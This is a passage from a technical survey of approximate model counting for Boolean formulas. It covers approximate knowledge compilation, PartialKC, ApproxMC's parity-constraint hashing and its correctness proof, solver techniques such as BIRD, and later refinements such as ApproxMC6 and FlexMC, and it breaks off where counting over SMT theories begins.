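Gupta and colleagues concluded that compile time grows exponentially with the number of variables at a fixed density, but their data did not settle whether circuit size does too. At a density of 0.2, size seemed to grow polynomially up to about 7,500 variables and faster after that. They conjectured that growth is at least quasi-polynomial, roughly like n^(log n), at every density. This cannot hold below one clause per six variables, because a random formula there almost always consists of small components that are close to trees, which have small circuits.

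### Circuits that may be slightly wrong

An approximate count does not require an exact circuit, and a circuit with a few errors might be much smaller. Whether it is depends on how one measures the errors, as *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel) explains. A weak ε-approximation gives the wrong value on at most a fraction ε of all 2ⁿ assignments to the n variables. A strong ε-approximation is wrong on at most ε · N assignments, where N is the number of models.

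Weak approximation is too loose for counting. The chain formula with 100 variables has 9.3 × 10²⁰ models among 1.3 × 10³⁰ assignments. The constant "false" is therefore wrong on fewer than one assignment in a billion, but its model count is 0. Auxiliary variables worsen this problem because they add assignments without adding models. A strong approximation always has between (1 − ε) and (1 + ε) times the true number of models, so counting its models gives a usable estimate.

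Some functions have no small circuit even under the weak definition. One such function has two groups of n variables and a table that marks certain pairs, one variable from each group. It is true when an odd number of marked pairs have both variables true. For suitable tables, every d-DNNF that weakly approximates the function with ε < 1/2 has size 2^Ω(n). The bound holds because the function is true about as often as it is false on every large balanced rectangle, so a large rectangle adds almost as many errors as correct models. The task is trivial at ε = 1/2, because either the constant "true" or the constant "false" is right on at least half the assignments.

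For strong approximation, de Colnet and Mengel use formulas with n variables and n/100 random parity conditions, each requiring an even number of chosen variables to be true. The constant "false" is a very good weak approximation, since a random assignment rarely meets all the conditions. But for most choices of conditions, a strong ε-approximation needs at least (1 − ε) · 2^(n/100) / 4 gates. With 10,000 variables and ε = 0.5, that is more than 10²⁹. Letting a rectangle include some non-models does not help, because for each model it covers beyond those in its largest error-free part, it also includes at least one non-model.

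These models are easy to count without compiling a circuit. Gaussian elimination finds the number r of independent parity conditions, and there are then exactly 2^(n − r) models. The exponential bound on circuit size therefore does not imply that counting is hard here.

Other functions become easier to compile when approximation is allowed. A knapsack function is true when the total weight of the true variables stays within a limit. Some knapsack functions need exponentially large OBDDs, but all of them have strong approximations by OBDDs of size polynomial in n and 1/ε. Karine Chubarian and György Turán extended this result to certain Bayesian classifiers in 2020.

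### PartialKC: compiling part of a formula

Another option is to build only part of the exact circuit and estimate the rest. *Fast Converging Anytime Model Counting* (Lai, Meel and Yap, 2022) presents PartialKC, a program that does this. Its circuits add two kinds of leaf, one that stores a number of models and one, written "?", that stands for an unexplored part.

In each pass, PartialKC works down from the root, following every part of an "and" gate. At a branching on x, it estimates the share of models with x true, chooses the true side with that probability and the false side otherwise, and explores only the side it chose. It marks the other side "?". When the remaining formula is small enough, it calls an exact counter, ExactMC, and stores the result. Later passes extend the same circuit. If no "?" remains, the count is exact.

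In a single pass, the program divides the count of the chosen side by the probability of choosing it. In the chain formula, x3 is true in 15 models and false in 6. If the program estimates the probability of "true" as 0.7, it returns 15/0.7 ≈ 21.4 or 6/0.3 = 20, and the average is 0.7 × 21.4 + 0.3 × 20 = 21. The result is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true count. With the correct probability, 15/21, both sides give exactly 21. PartialKC therefore compiles both sides on a small set of variables to estimate this probability well.

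Over several passes, the program weights each branch by how often it has visited that branch, and Lai and colleagues prove that the estimate remains unbiased. Using exact counts for finished parts can change the average, but only because true values replace estimates.

Being unbiased is a weak guarantee. If the program put the probability of x3 being true at 0.01, a single pass would return about 6 in 99 cases out of 100 and 1,500 in the remaining one, though the average would still be 21. PartialKC has no PAC guarantee, and no user-set tolerance ε or error probability δ. Unbiasedness does give a probabilistic lower bound, but no upper bound. An estimate is at least ten times the true count with probability at most 0.1, so an estimate of one million means, with 90 per cent confidence, that there are at least 100,000 models. Replacing every "?" with 0 models gives a lower bound that holds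 with certainty, and replacing it with all possible assignments gives such an upper bound, but the two are usually far apart.

Lai and colleagues simplified 1,214 formulas with the same preprocessor, then ran seven counters on them with limits of 5,000 seconds and 8 GB of memory. SampleSearch and STS are older sampling counters without a PAC guarantee. ApproxMC ran with ε = 4 and δ = 0.2. The last column gives the number of answers within a factor of 5 of the true count, for the 1,012 formulas whose count was available.

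| Counter | Formulas answered | Within a factor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | 918 | exact |
| SharpSAT-TD | 929 | exact |
| ExactMC | 966 | exact |
| PartialKC | 1,103 | 984 |
| STS | 971 | 727 |
| SampleSearch | 585 | 463 |
| ApproxMC | 892 | all that could be checked |

PartialKC reached the exact count on 933 formulas, more than D4 and SharpSAT-TD but fewer than ExactMC, which does not spend time on sampling. On 940 formulas, its answer was within about 10 per cent of the true count (ε = 0.1). For 28 of the formulas with a known count, it gave no answer or one off by more than a factor of 5.

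PartialKC returned an answer on 123 formulas that none of the three exact counters solved. The true counts came from running the exact counters for up to four hours, so the test could not check accuracy on formulas they could not count in that time. Users have the most reason to accept an estimate for those formulas.

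## Approximate counting with random parity constraints

ApproxMC, the leading PAC counter, divides a formula's models at random into many small parts, counts the models in one part with a SAT solver and multiplies that count by the number of parts. Unlike PartialKC, it does not build a circuit.

### Dividing the models into cells

A parity constraint, or XOR constraint, specifies whether the number of true variables in a given set is even or odd. Every assignment satisfies either a parity constraint or its opposite, so m constraints divide the models into 2ᵐ groups, called cells. If the cells are roughly equal in size, the total number of models is close to 2ᵐ times the number in one cell.

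In the chain formula, 11 of the 21 models have x1 = x6, and doubling that count gives an estimate of 22. Also requiring x2 = x5 leaves 7 models, so the estimate becomes 4 × 7 = 28. The table lists the estimate from every cell, including the cells formed by adding a third constraint, x3 = x4.

| Constraints | Models in each cell | Possible estimates |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = x6 | 11, 10 | 22, 20 |
| also x2 = x5 | 7, 4, 6, 4 | 28, 16, 24, 16 |
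| also x3 = x4 | 3, 4, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 2 | 24, 32, 16, 16, 16, 32, 16, 16 |

The average estimate in each row is 21, because the cells together contain every model once. But the individual estimates get worse as the cells get smaller. One model more or less in the cell changes the estimate by 4 with two constraints and by 8 with three.

### Why the constraints are random

A fixed constraint may not split the models at all. If a formula forces x1 and x6 to be equal, for example, the constraint x1 = x6 puts all the models in one cell, and the estimate is either twice the true count or 0. ApproxMC therefore includes each variable in the constraint with probability 1/2 and chooses even or odd parity with equal probability.

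The last coin makes any given assignment satisfy the constraint with probability 1/2. Two different assignments both satisfy it with probability 1/4, as if they were independent. They differ on at least one variable, and whatever the other coins show, the coin for that variable determines whether the two assignments have the same parity, so they do with probability 1/2. If they do, the last coin determines whether both satisfy the constraint or both fail it. With m separate constraints, one assignment lands in the chosen cell with probability 1/2ᵐ, and two different assignments both land there with probability 1/4ᵐ.

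This property, called pairwise independence, limits how much the cell size can vary. Let N be the number of models, X the number in the chosen cell and μ = N/2ᵐ the average of X. The variance of a sum of pairwise independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so the variance of X is

N · (1/2ᵐ) · (1 − 1/2ᵐ) ≤ μ.

The standard deviation of X is therefore at most √μ, however the formula's models are arranged. If a cell has 100 models on average, the typical error is at most 10 per cent, and if it has 25, the typical error is at most 20 per cent. The estimate 2ᵐX has a standard deviation of √(N(2ᵐ − 1)), which for the chain formula is 4.6 with one random constraint, 7.9 with two and 12.1 with three.

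Any three assignments also behave independently, but four may not. If three assignments satisfy a parity constraint, so does the assignment that makes a variable true exactly when an odd number of the three do. Standard bounds for fully independent events therefore do not apply to the models in a cell, and the proof below uses only the variance.

### From Stockmeyer to ApproxMC

The method began in complexity theory. Fortnow (2005), in *Beyond NP*, notes that Stockmeyer's 1983 theorem on approximate counting built on ideas of Michael Sipser. Both used hash functions, which in model counting assign each model to a random cell.

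Stockmeyer also found a way to sharpen a rough estimate. If a formula has N models, eight copies of it with separate variables have N⁸ models together. If an estimate of N⁸ is within a factor of 2, its eighth root is within a factor of 2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09 of N. For example, eight copies of the chain formula have 48 variables and 21⁸ ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁰ models, and an estimate within a factor of 2 has an eighth root between 19.3 and 22.9. But the copies make the formula much larger, and SAT solvers are sensitive to size. Chakraborty and colleagues write in their survey that Stockmeyer's method needs too many solver calls on formulas that are too large. They also tried a later method by Bellare, Goldreich and Petrank, which uses hash functions with much more independence, but it did not scale beyond 20 variables.

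Random parity constraints came from Valiant and Vazirani (1986), who used them to cut a formula's models down to one and so show that SAT stays hard when a formula has at most one model. *Model Counting: A New Strategy for Obtaining Good Bounds* (Gomes, Sabharwal and Selman, 2006) turned the same constraints into a practical way to bound a count. Its program, MBound, adds s random parity constraints to a formula, uses an ordinary SAT solver to check whether any model is left, and repeats this t times with new constraints.

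If seven independent trials, each adding s random parity constraints, all leave at least one model, we can conclude with more than 99 per cent confidence that the formula has at least 2^(s − 1) models. If it had fewer, the average number left after s constraints would be below 1/2, so each trial would leave a model with probability below 1/2, and all seven would do so with probability below 1/128.

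This argument requires only that each model satisfy a constraint with probability 1/2, which is also true of short constraints, those on only a few variables. Upper bounds need pairwise independence, which short constraints lack. For example, two models that differ in a single variable usually both satisfy or both violate a short constraint. A cell can therefore easily be empty even though the formula has many models.

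Gomes and colleagues tested MBound on combinatorial problems that were far too hard for exact counters. For a Ramsey problem, which asks for colourings of a network that avoid certain patterns, it gave a lower bound of 2⁶⁴ models with 99 per cent confidence in under two hours. The exact counter Relsat had found 194,127 models after 12 hours. But MBound gives only a lower bound, an upper bound or no answer, and the user has to choose five settings, including the number of constraints. A good choice depends on the unknown count.

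Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2013) removed these settings in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*. The first version of ApproxMC took a formula, ε and δ, and found the right number of constraints itself. It also counted the models in the cell, whereas MBound only checked whether there were any, and this count gave ApproxMC an error bound on both sides. Earlier hashing methods with strong guarantees needed cells of about n² models for n variables, while the size of ApproxMC's cells depended only on ε.

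This version tried one constraint, then two, and so on, drawing a new set each time, so the number of solver calls grew linearly with the number of variables. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Improvements in Approximate Counting for Probabilistic Inference* (2016), reduced this to logarithmic growth. Counters in late 2026 still rely on the same combination of parity constraints, a variance bound and a median, according to *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (2026).

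### The algorithm

The 2016 version takes a formula, a set of n variables to count over, a tolerance ε and an error probability δ.

1. Set the threshold for a small cell to 1 + 9.84 · (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) · (1 + 1/ε)².
2. Look for that many models of the formula itself. If there are fewer, return their exact number and stop.
3. Set the number of rounds t to 17 · log₂(3/δ), rounded up.
4. At the start of each round, draw n − 1 random parity constraints on the n variables and put them in a fixed order.
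5. Find the smallest m for which the formula and the first m constraints together have fewer models than the threshold.
6. Multiply the number of models in this cell by 2ᵐ and record the result. If even n − 1 constraints leave too many models, record nothing.
7. After t rounds, return the median of the recorded numbers.

For ε = 0.8 the threshold is 73, so ApproxMC would stop at step 2 on the chain formula and return exactly 21.

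Steps 2 and 5 use a saturating counter, which counts exactly up to a limit and then reports only that the limit was reached. It calls a SAT solver to find a model, adds a clause that excludes that model, and repeats. For example, the clause that excludes the model 111111 of the chain formula is (not x1 or not x2 or ... or not x6). In a projected count, the clause contains only the chosen variables, so each of their settings counts once. The counter stops when it reaches the limit or the solver proves that no models remain. A cell with 7 models takes 8 solver calls, and a cell that reaches the limit of 73 takes 73.

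The solver must handle ordinary clauses and parity constraints together. ApproxMC uses CryptoMiniSat, a SAT solver that accepts parity constraints directly. Encoding a parity constraint on k variables as ordinary clauses takes 2^(k − 1) clauses unless the encoding adds new variables.

Because step 5 always uses the constraints in the same order, each additional constraint can only remove models from the cell. If 20 constraints leave a small cell, so do 21, and if 10 leave a large one, so do 9. The search can therefore skip values of m. It starts at the value from the previous round, which is usually close, and tries its neighbours. If that fails, it doubles m until the cell is small and then repeatedly halves the remaining interval. The starting point affects only the running time, not the smallest m that leaves a small cell. The 2013 version drew new constraints for every m, so its cells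 were not guaranteed to shrink as m grew. After the first few rounds it skipped small values of m, but without an analysis of whether the guarantee still held.

The new search greatly reduced solver calls and running time. On a 15,475-variable formula from program synthesis, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, the 2013 version needed 34,815 solver calls and 20,557 seconds, while the 2016 version needed 2,308 calls and 1,778 seconds.

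### Why one round is usually right

A round succeeds if its result is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. For a formula with one million models and ε = 0.8, that means a result between about 556,000 and 1.8 million. Each round fails with probability at most 0.36.

The average cell has 244 models after 12 constraints, 122 after 13, 61 after 14 and 30.5 after 15. The round stops at the first cell with fewer than 73 models, and it can go wrong in four ways.

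- It stops at 12 constraints or earlier. Since cells only shrink, the cell at 12 must then have fewer than 73 models, although the average is 244.
- It stops at 13 with too low a result. This takes a cell of fewer than 68 models. Too high a result is impossible, because 72 models give an estimate of only 72 × 2¹³ ≈ 590,000.
- It stops at 14 with too low a result, which takes a cell of fewer than 34 models. Again the result cannot be too high.
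- It stops at 15 or later and is wrong. In this case the cell at 15 has fewer than 17 or more than 44 models. With 17 to 44 models, the cell would be small enough for the search to stop by then, and its estimate would be between 557,000 and 1.44 million.

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the last case. A random quantity differs from its average by a or more with probability at most its variance divided by a². The variance at 15 constraints is at most 30.5, and the permitted distance is 30.5 · ε/(1 + ε) ≈ 13.6, so the probability is at most 30.5/13.6² ≈ 0.166. The first three cases involve only cells that are too small, for which a sharper inequality holds. For β below 1, X is at most βμ with probability at most 1/(1 + (1 − β)²μ).

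| Constraints | Average cell | Failure | Bound for one million models | Bound for any count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 244 | below 73 | 0.008 | 0.016 |
| 13 | 122 | below 68 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| 14 | 61 | below 34 | 0.077 | 0.092 |
| 15 | 30.5 | below 17 or above 44 | 0.166 | 0.203 |

The probability that at least one of these events occurs is at most the sum of the bounds, which is 0.29 for one million models and 0.36 in general.

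The general proof replaces 15 by the largest m for which the average cell size μ is still at least 4.92 · (1 + 1/ε)². Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability of the last case by (1 + 1/ε)²/μ, which is at most 1/4.92 ≈ 0.203 for every ε. Removing a constraint doubles the average cell size, which gives the other three bounds. The threshold is just high enough that a cell of normal size at this m always counts as small.

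In *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every logical step. They found that the bound of 0.016 holds only if ε is at most 1, a condition missing from the original proof. For larger ε they proved a bound of 0.092 instead. The total is then about 0.44, which is below one half, so the method still works but needs more rounds.

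### Why the median is almost always right

If each of the t rounds fails with probability at most 0.36, independently of the others, then at least half of them fail, as they must for a wrong median, with probability at most

2.29 · (2 · √(0.36 × 0.64))ᵗ = 2.29 · 0.96ᵗ.

The square root appears because a given pattern of failures in exactly half the rounds has probability at most (0.36 × 0.64)^(t/2), and there are at most 2ᵗ patterns. Patterns with more failures are less likely, and including them in the sum gives the factor 2.29.

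The formula for t follows from this bound. Since 0.96¹⁷ is just under 1/2, every 17 rounds halve the bound. After 17 · log₂(3/δ) rounds, 0.96ᵗ is at most δ/3, and the whole bound is below δ.

The median of the results works better than the average would, because a single very large result can distort an average. The median does not depend on how far off the wrong results are, as long as they are in the minority.

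### What a tighter guarantee costs

The table gives the threshold and the number of rounds for two values of each parameter. The last column is their product, which is the largest number of solver calls needed to count one cell in every round. The total number of solver calls is larger because each round has to examine several cells.

| ε | δ | Threshold | Rounds | Calls for one cell per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
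| 0.8 | 0.2 | 73 | 67 | 4,891 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 73 | 101 | 7,373 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,300 | 67 | 87,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,300 | 101 | 131,300 |

Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 makes the threshold about 18 times as large. For small ε, halving ε roughly quadruples the threshold, because the relative error of a cell with μ models is about 1/√μ. Halving δ always adds 17 rounds, so reducing δ from 0.2 to 0.05 increases the number of rounds by only half.

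Both formulas are conservative. An exact calculation shows that if each round fails with probability 0.36, the probability that at least five of nine rounds fail is 0.19. Nine rounds are therefore enough for δ = 0.2, and Tan and colleagues use nine. For the 2013 version, with ε = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the developers took t = 41 from a table of exact values, where their formula would have given 172. *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting* (Lei, Takisaka and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the standard threshold formula was chosen to keep the proof simple, and that other values run faster while preserving the guarantee.

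The results are usually much closer to the true count than the guarantee requires. Chakraborty and colleagues compared the 2016 version with the exact counter sharpSAT at ε = 0.8. Every answer was within the tolerance, with a geometric mean error of 2.1 per cent. In the example with one million models, most rounds stop at 14 constraints, where the standard deviation is at most 13 per cent of the average, and taking the median reduces the error further. Tan and colleagues give a small example in which two pigeons are placed in five holes so that no hole holds both. It has 180 models, since a pigeon may occupy several holes at once, and ApproxMC returned 184. Any answer from 100 to 324 would have been within the tolerance.

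### What the guarantee covers

Like every PAC guarantee, ApproxMC's holds for any formula. It also covers projected counts, but it assumes that the random bits are fair and independent. For the 2013 experiments, Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi used bits generated from radioactive decay. Tan and colleagues later found that the ApproxMC program's random bits were slightly biased and that certain starting values could put the program in an endless loop. They also found a bug in how CryptoMiniSat handled parity constraints. None of these problems had come up in earlier use, and the developers have fixed them.

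The guarantee also applies only to a run that finishes. If time runs out after some of the rounds, the median of the completed ones is still within the tolerance, but with lower confidence (at least about 0.75 after five rounds). This assumes that the time a round takes is independent of its result. The 2013 program drew new constraints whenever the solver spent more than 2,500 seconds on one cell, which the proof does not allow for. If cells with many models take longer to count, this replaces large cells with smaller ones and makes the estimate too low.

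The guarantee does not limit the running time. The 2016 paper bounds the number of solver calls by a constant times log n · log(1/δ)/ε², but a single call may take exponential time. For DNF formulas, each call takes polynomial time, because the solver can take each cube in turn, fix its literals and solve the remaining parity constraints as linear equations. ApproxMC therefore approximates DNF counts in polynomial time, as the Karp–Luby method does.

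For CNF formulas, the time per solver call varies widely. Two formulas from the 2016 tests, enqueueSeqSK and karatsuba, have 16,466 and 19,594 variables. ApproxMC made 2,207 solver calls on the first and finished in 193 seconds, less than a tenth of a second per call. On the second it made 1,378 calls, which took 23,554 seconds, or about 17 seconds each.

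## What parity constraints cost, and how approximate counters reduce it

ApproxMC spends nearly all its time inside the SAT solver. In *BIRD*, Soos and Meel (2019) measured the share at more than 99.99 per cent for the 2016 version. Each solver call combines the original formula with random parity constraints, sometimes hundreds of them, each containing about half of the variables being counted. Newer versions are faster because they handle these constraints better, shorten them, or make fewer solver calls.

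### Why long parity constraints are hard for a SAT solver

The condition that an even number of x1, x2 and x3 be true takes four clauses:

(x1 or x2 or not x3) and (x1 or not x2 or x3) and (not x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or not x3)

Requiring an even number of three variables to be true takes four clauses, each excluding one of the four assignments with an odd number of true variables. A clause that omitted a variable would also exclude an allowed assignment, because flipping that variable changes the parity. A parity constraint on k variables therefore needs 2^(k−1) clauses of length k, or about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ for k = 50.

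Adding new variables avoids this growth. To require an even number of true variables among x1 to x6, a program can introduce y and require even parity on x1, x2, x3 and y, and again on y, x4, x5 and x6. Each piece takes 8 clauses, so the constraint takes 16 instead of 32. A constraint on 50 variables becomes 24 pieces with a total of 192 clauses and 23 new variables. Soos and Meel tried several sizes and found that pieces of four variables worked best.

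The encoding is now small, but a solver that reasons only with clauses still handles it inefficiently. It can deduce the value of x6 only after it has set x1 through x5. It also cannot easily combine constraints. Suppose an even number of x1, x2, x3 and x4 must be true, and an odd number of x1, x2, x3 and x5. Adding the two constraints cancels x1, x2 and x3 and shows that exactly one of x4 and x5 is true. To deduce this from clauses, the solver has to work through the cases for x1, x2 and x3, and the number of cases doubles with each shared variable.

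Beame and Sun (2026), in *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations*, explain why parity constraints can be hard for solvers that learn clauses from contradictions. Such a solver in effect produces a proof in a system called Resolution, and some contradictory sets of parity constraints require exponentially long Resolution proofs. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, can detect the same contradictions in polynomial time.

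### Gaussian elimination inside the solver

CryptoMiniSat runs Gaussian elimination on the parity constraints while it searches on the clauses. Each time the search sets a variable, elimination checks for values that the constraints now force. *Extending Clause Learning SAT Solvers with Complete Parity Reasoning (extended version)* (2012) showed that a variant, Gauss–Jordan elimination, finds all of these values. This variant takes much more computation than forcing values clause by clause.

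Early versions of CryptoMiniSat stored parity constraints and clauses separately. They then had to switch off important simplifications, such as eliminating a variable, for every variable in a parity constraint. BIRD, the method that Soos and Meel introduced, removes this restriction by moving back and forth between the two forms:

1. Write every parity constraint as clauses, in pieces of four variables.
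2. Simplify all the clauses with the usual techniques.
3. Recover the parity constraints from the simplified clauses.
4. Search, with Gauss–Jordan elimination on the recovered constraints.
5. When the next simplification is due, discard the recovered constraints and return to step 2.

Recovering the constraint is the difficult step because simplification alters its clauses. If the solver learns (x1 or x2), it deletes the longer clause (x1 or x2 or not x3) and shortens (x1 or not x2 or x3) to (x1 or x3). The remaining clauses still imply the constraint, so BIRD checks whether they imply each of the original four clauses instead of looking for exact copies.

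In a test on 1,896 formulas, ApproxMC3, the version with BIRD, finished 648 more than the 2016 version within 5,000 seconds. It was on average 284 times as fast on formulas that both versions finished and that took more than a second. Both versions used the same counting algorithm, so the gain came from the solver.

In *Tinted, Detached, and Lazy CNF-XOR solving and its Applications to Counting*, Soos, Gocht and Meel found that the solver still wasted time on clauses that only repeated information the elimination step already had. ApproxMC4 removes these clauses from the ordinary forcing step. It also reuses models between calls. The constraints come in a fixed order, so a model found with 14 constraints also satisfies the first 13. These and other changes let it finish 77 more formulas than ApproxMC3.

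Beame and Sun go further with a solver called Xorcle, which can branch on a statement such as "x1 and x2 differ" and learn clauses made of such statements. It solved more cryptographic formulas than any other solver they tested, including CryptoMiniSat. Their tests did not include the formulas that approximate counters generate.

### Where run time peaks on random formulas

Clauses combined with parity constraints remain hard to solve even with elimination. In *The Hard Problems Are Almost Everywhere For Random CNF-XOR Formulas*, Dudek, Meel and Vardi (2017) ran CryptoMiniSat on random three-literal clauses together with random parity constraints, with 1 to 4 clauses and 0.3 to 0.9 parity constraints per variable. They took the median time over 100 formulas for each number of variables, up to the size at which a run took 10 seconds. This time grew exponentially with the number of variables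 at every density they tested, even where the solver could handle the clauses alone, and the parity constraints alone, in polynomial time.

With 2 clauses and 0.3 parity constraints per variable, the best fit for the running time was 0.00152 · 2^(0.0348n), so the time doubled with about every 29 additional variables. The density of parity constraints at which the time grew fastest depended on the number of clauses.

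| Clauses per variable | Parity constraints per variable at the peak | Point where the expected number of models falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.42 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. A random clause of three literals excludes one assignment in eight, and a parity constraint excludes half. With r clauses and s parity constraints per variable, the expected number of models is 2ⁿ · (7/8)^(rn) · (1/2)^(sn), which equals 1 when s = 1 − 0.193r. Dudek, Meel and Vardi proved in *Combining the k-CNF and XOR Phase-Transitions* (2017) that formulas above this line almost never have a model. In their experiments, formulas changed from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable along a nearly straight line.

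This is a problem for ApproxMC, which adds parity constraints until only a few dozen models are left in the cell. For a random formula with 200 variables and 400 clauses, the expected count is about 2¹²³, so the search ends at roughly 117 constraints, or 0.585 per variable, which is very close to the peak.

Dudek and colleagues suggest an explanation. Changing one variable violates about half of the parity constraints, so any two assignments that satisfy every constraint differ in many variables. They proved that the solutions lie in small, widely separated groups, and a solver that has nearly found a solution cannot reach one by changing a few values.

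### Examining fewer cells

The logarithmic search for the number of constraints, introduced in 2016, reduces how many cells the solver has to examine. If 500 constraints are needed, the solver examines about 18 cells instead of 500.

In *On the Sparsity of XORs in Approximate Model Counting*, Agrawal, Bhavishya and Meel tested the effect of the search directly by replacing the one-by-one search in SparseCount, a counter with short parity constraints, with a logarithmic one. The new version, SparseCount2, was on average 11 times as fast and finished 379 of 1,896 formulas within 4,500 seconds, compared with 90 for SparseCount.

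### Drawing constraints from an independent support

The parity constraints need only include variables from an independent support, a set whose values determine all the other variables that matter. Any two distinct models therefore differ on at least one variable in the support. The proof that two models fall into the chosen cell independently requires only that they differ on at least one hashed variable, so the guarantee still holds.

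Constraints over the support can be much smaller than constraints over all the variables. In the tests of Ganak2, the median formula had 2,297 variables and the median support, after simplification, had 89. A constraint over all 2,297 variables would contain about 1,148 of them and take 573 pieces of four variables, with 4,584 clauses. A constraint over 89 variables contains about 44 and takes 21 pieces, with 168 clauses. Sixty constraints over the support add 1,200 new variables, compared with about 34,000 for sixty constraints over all the variables.

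Preprocessing with Arjun can make an otherwise infeasible count feasible. Shaw and Meel (2026), in *CSB*, describe a test on 661 formulas in which ApproxMC finished 473 more with Arjun than without it.

### Sparse constraints

Another way to shorten a constraint is to include each variable with a probability f well below 1/2. This breaks the proof because, as with MBound's short constraints, similar models tend to fall in the same cell. If two models differ in a single variable and one is in the chosen cell after 20 constraints, the other is also there with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for f = 0.05, compared with about one in a million for f = 1/2.

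The error bound in ApproxMC's proof is the variance of the cell size divided by a multiple of μ², where μ is the average cell size. The variance is at most μ, so the error bound shrinks as cells grow. For sparse constraints, the best variance bound that Agrawal and colleagues could find was proportional to μ², which makes the error bound a constant, so larger cells do not give a better guarantee.

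The bound can still show whether a count is right within a constant factor, and SparseCount2 builds on that. It checks only whether a cell is empty, and uses Stockmeyer's trick of counting several copies of the formula at once to reach the required precision. For ε = 0.8, it needs three copies. For δ = 0.2 and a formula with 100 variables, its proof also requires more than 1,700 rounds.

In 2020 tests by Agrawal and colleagues, ApproxMC3, which uses dense constraints, finished 1,169 formulas, while SparseCount2 finished 379. ApproxMC3 was faster on every formula, and 569 times faster on average where both finished. On one formula with 313 variables, ApproxMC3 took 0.02 seconds and SparseCount2 took 100 seconds. Both programs used the same SAT solver, so the difference came from SparseCount2's extra copies and rounds.

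Sparse constraints are not always easier for the solver. In the random formulas of Dudek and colleagues with two clauses per variable, the rate of growth was the same for every f between 0.15 and 0.9. As f decreased further, the rate rose to a peak at f between 0.05 and 0.1, then fell.

Agrawal and colleagues mention a later construction by Meel and S. Akshay, also from 2020, that revived the idea by varying the density from one constraint to the next. It has a stronger bound on the variance, sped up counting on some formulas, and became part of ApproxMC5. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* shows that the variance for a given set of constraints depends on how unevenly those parities and their sums split the models. In the chain formula, a constraint on x1 alone splits the 21 models into 13 and 8, while a constraint on x1 and x6 splits them into 11 and 10.

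### Rounding small cells up

The original proof counts results that are too low and results that are too high together. But the median is too low or too high only if at least half the results are wrong in the same direction. Yang and Meel (2025) use this in *Rounding meets approximate model counting* to reduce the number of rounds in ApproxMC6. If a cell has fewer models than a fixed floor, the program multiplies the floor by 2ᵐ instead of the actual number of models.

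For example, if a formula has one million models and ε = 0.8, any estimate between 556,000 and 1.8 million is acceptable. The table uses a threshold of 52 models and a floor of about 27.6, the values that the optimization in the next part gives for δ = 0.001.

| Constraints at the end of the round | Possible results | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | at most 418,000 | always too low |
| 14 | 452,000 to 836,000 | too low if the cell has fewer than 34 models |
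| 15 | 904,000 to 1.67 million | none |
| 16 or more | at least 1.81 million | always too high |

Without the floor, a round that ended at 15 constraints with 10 models in the cell would return 328,000, which is too low. With the floor, a result can be too low only if the cell at 13 or 14 constraints is unusually small, and the inequalities from the original proof limit the probability of that to 0.10. A result is too high only if the cell at 15 constraints has 52 or more models, compared with an average of 30.5, and the probability of that is at most 0.06.

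For an arbitrary count, a single round's estimate is too low with probability at most 0.135 and too high with probability at most 0.119. Over 13 rounds, the median is too low with probability below 0.0007 and too high with probability below 0.0004, and before rounding these bounds sum to just under 0.001. Treating both errors as one kind of failure, with probability 0.254 per round, would give a weaker bound of 0.026 for the same 13 rounds.

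The gain is greatest when δ is small, because the older versions then need many rounds. For δ = 0.001, the 2016 formula gives 197 rounds, and even an exact calculation for that version gives more than 100, while ApproxMC6 needs 19. Yang and Meel report that ApproxMC6 finished 204 more of 1,890 formulas than its predecessor and was four times as fast.

### Choosing the parameters systematically

ApproxMC6 still used the old formula for the threshold, and each change to the algorithm required a new proof with many separate cases. Lei and colleagues replaced the fixed numbers in the existing proof with symbols and noted which inequalities each step needed. Any values that satisfy these inequalities give a correct counter, so the remaining problem is to find the ones that minimize the number of rounds times the threshold. That product is roughly proportional to the number of solver calls.

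The optimization has eight parameters. Lei and colleagues proved that only two of them, the threshold and a number that sets the floor, determine the best solution, so a simple search finds it in under a second. The resulting counter, FlexMC, runs the same algorithm as ApproxMC6 with different parameter values. The table gives both sets of values for δ = 0.001.

| ε | Counter | Threshold | Rounds | Product | Speed-up |
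|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ApproxMC6 | 72 | 19 | 1,368 | |
| 0.8 | FlexMC | 52 | 13 | 676 | 1.65 |
| 0.4 | ApproxMC6 | 155 | 37 | 5,735 | |
| 0.4 | FlexMC | 163 | 13 | 2,119 | 2.46 |

For ε = 0.4, FlexMC uses a slightly larger threshold than ApproxMC6 but about a third as many rounds. ApproxMC6 bounds the probability that a round's estimate is too low at 0.262 and too high at 0.169, and the larger bound mostly determines the number of rounds. FlexMC lowers these bounds to 0.137 and 0.117. The measured speed-ups are 80 to 90 per cent of those predicted from the products of threshold and number of rounds. The average error was 2.7 per cent for ε = 0.8 and 1.4 per cent for ε = 0.4.

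A separate 2025 version, ApproxMC7, sets the threshold to 1, so it only checks whether cells are empty. It is faster than ApproxMC6, but its guarantee holds only for ε greater than 1.

### Counting over machine integers and real numbers

Programs and control systems are easier to describe with numbers than with true-or-false variables. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) extends SAT to formulas with integers, real numbers, arrays and bit-vectors (the fixed-width integers that computers store).

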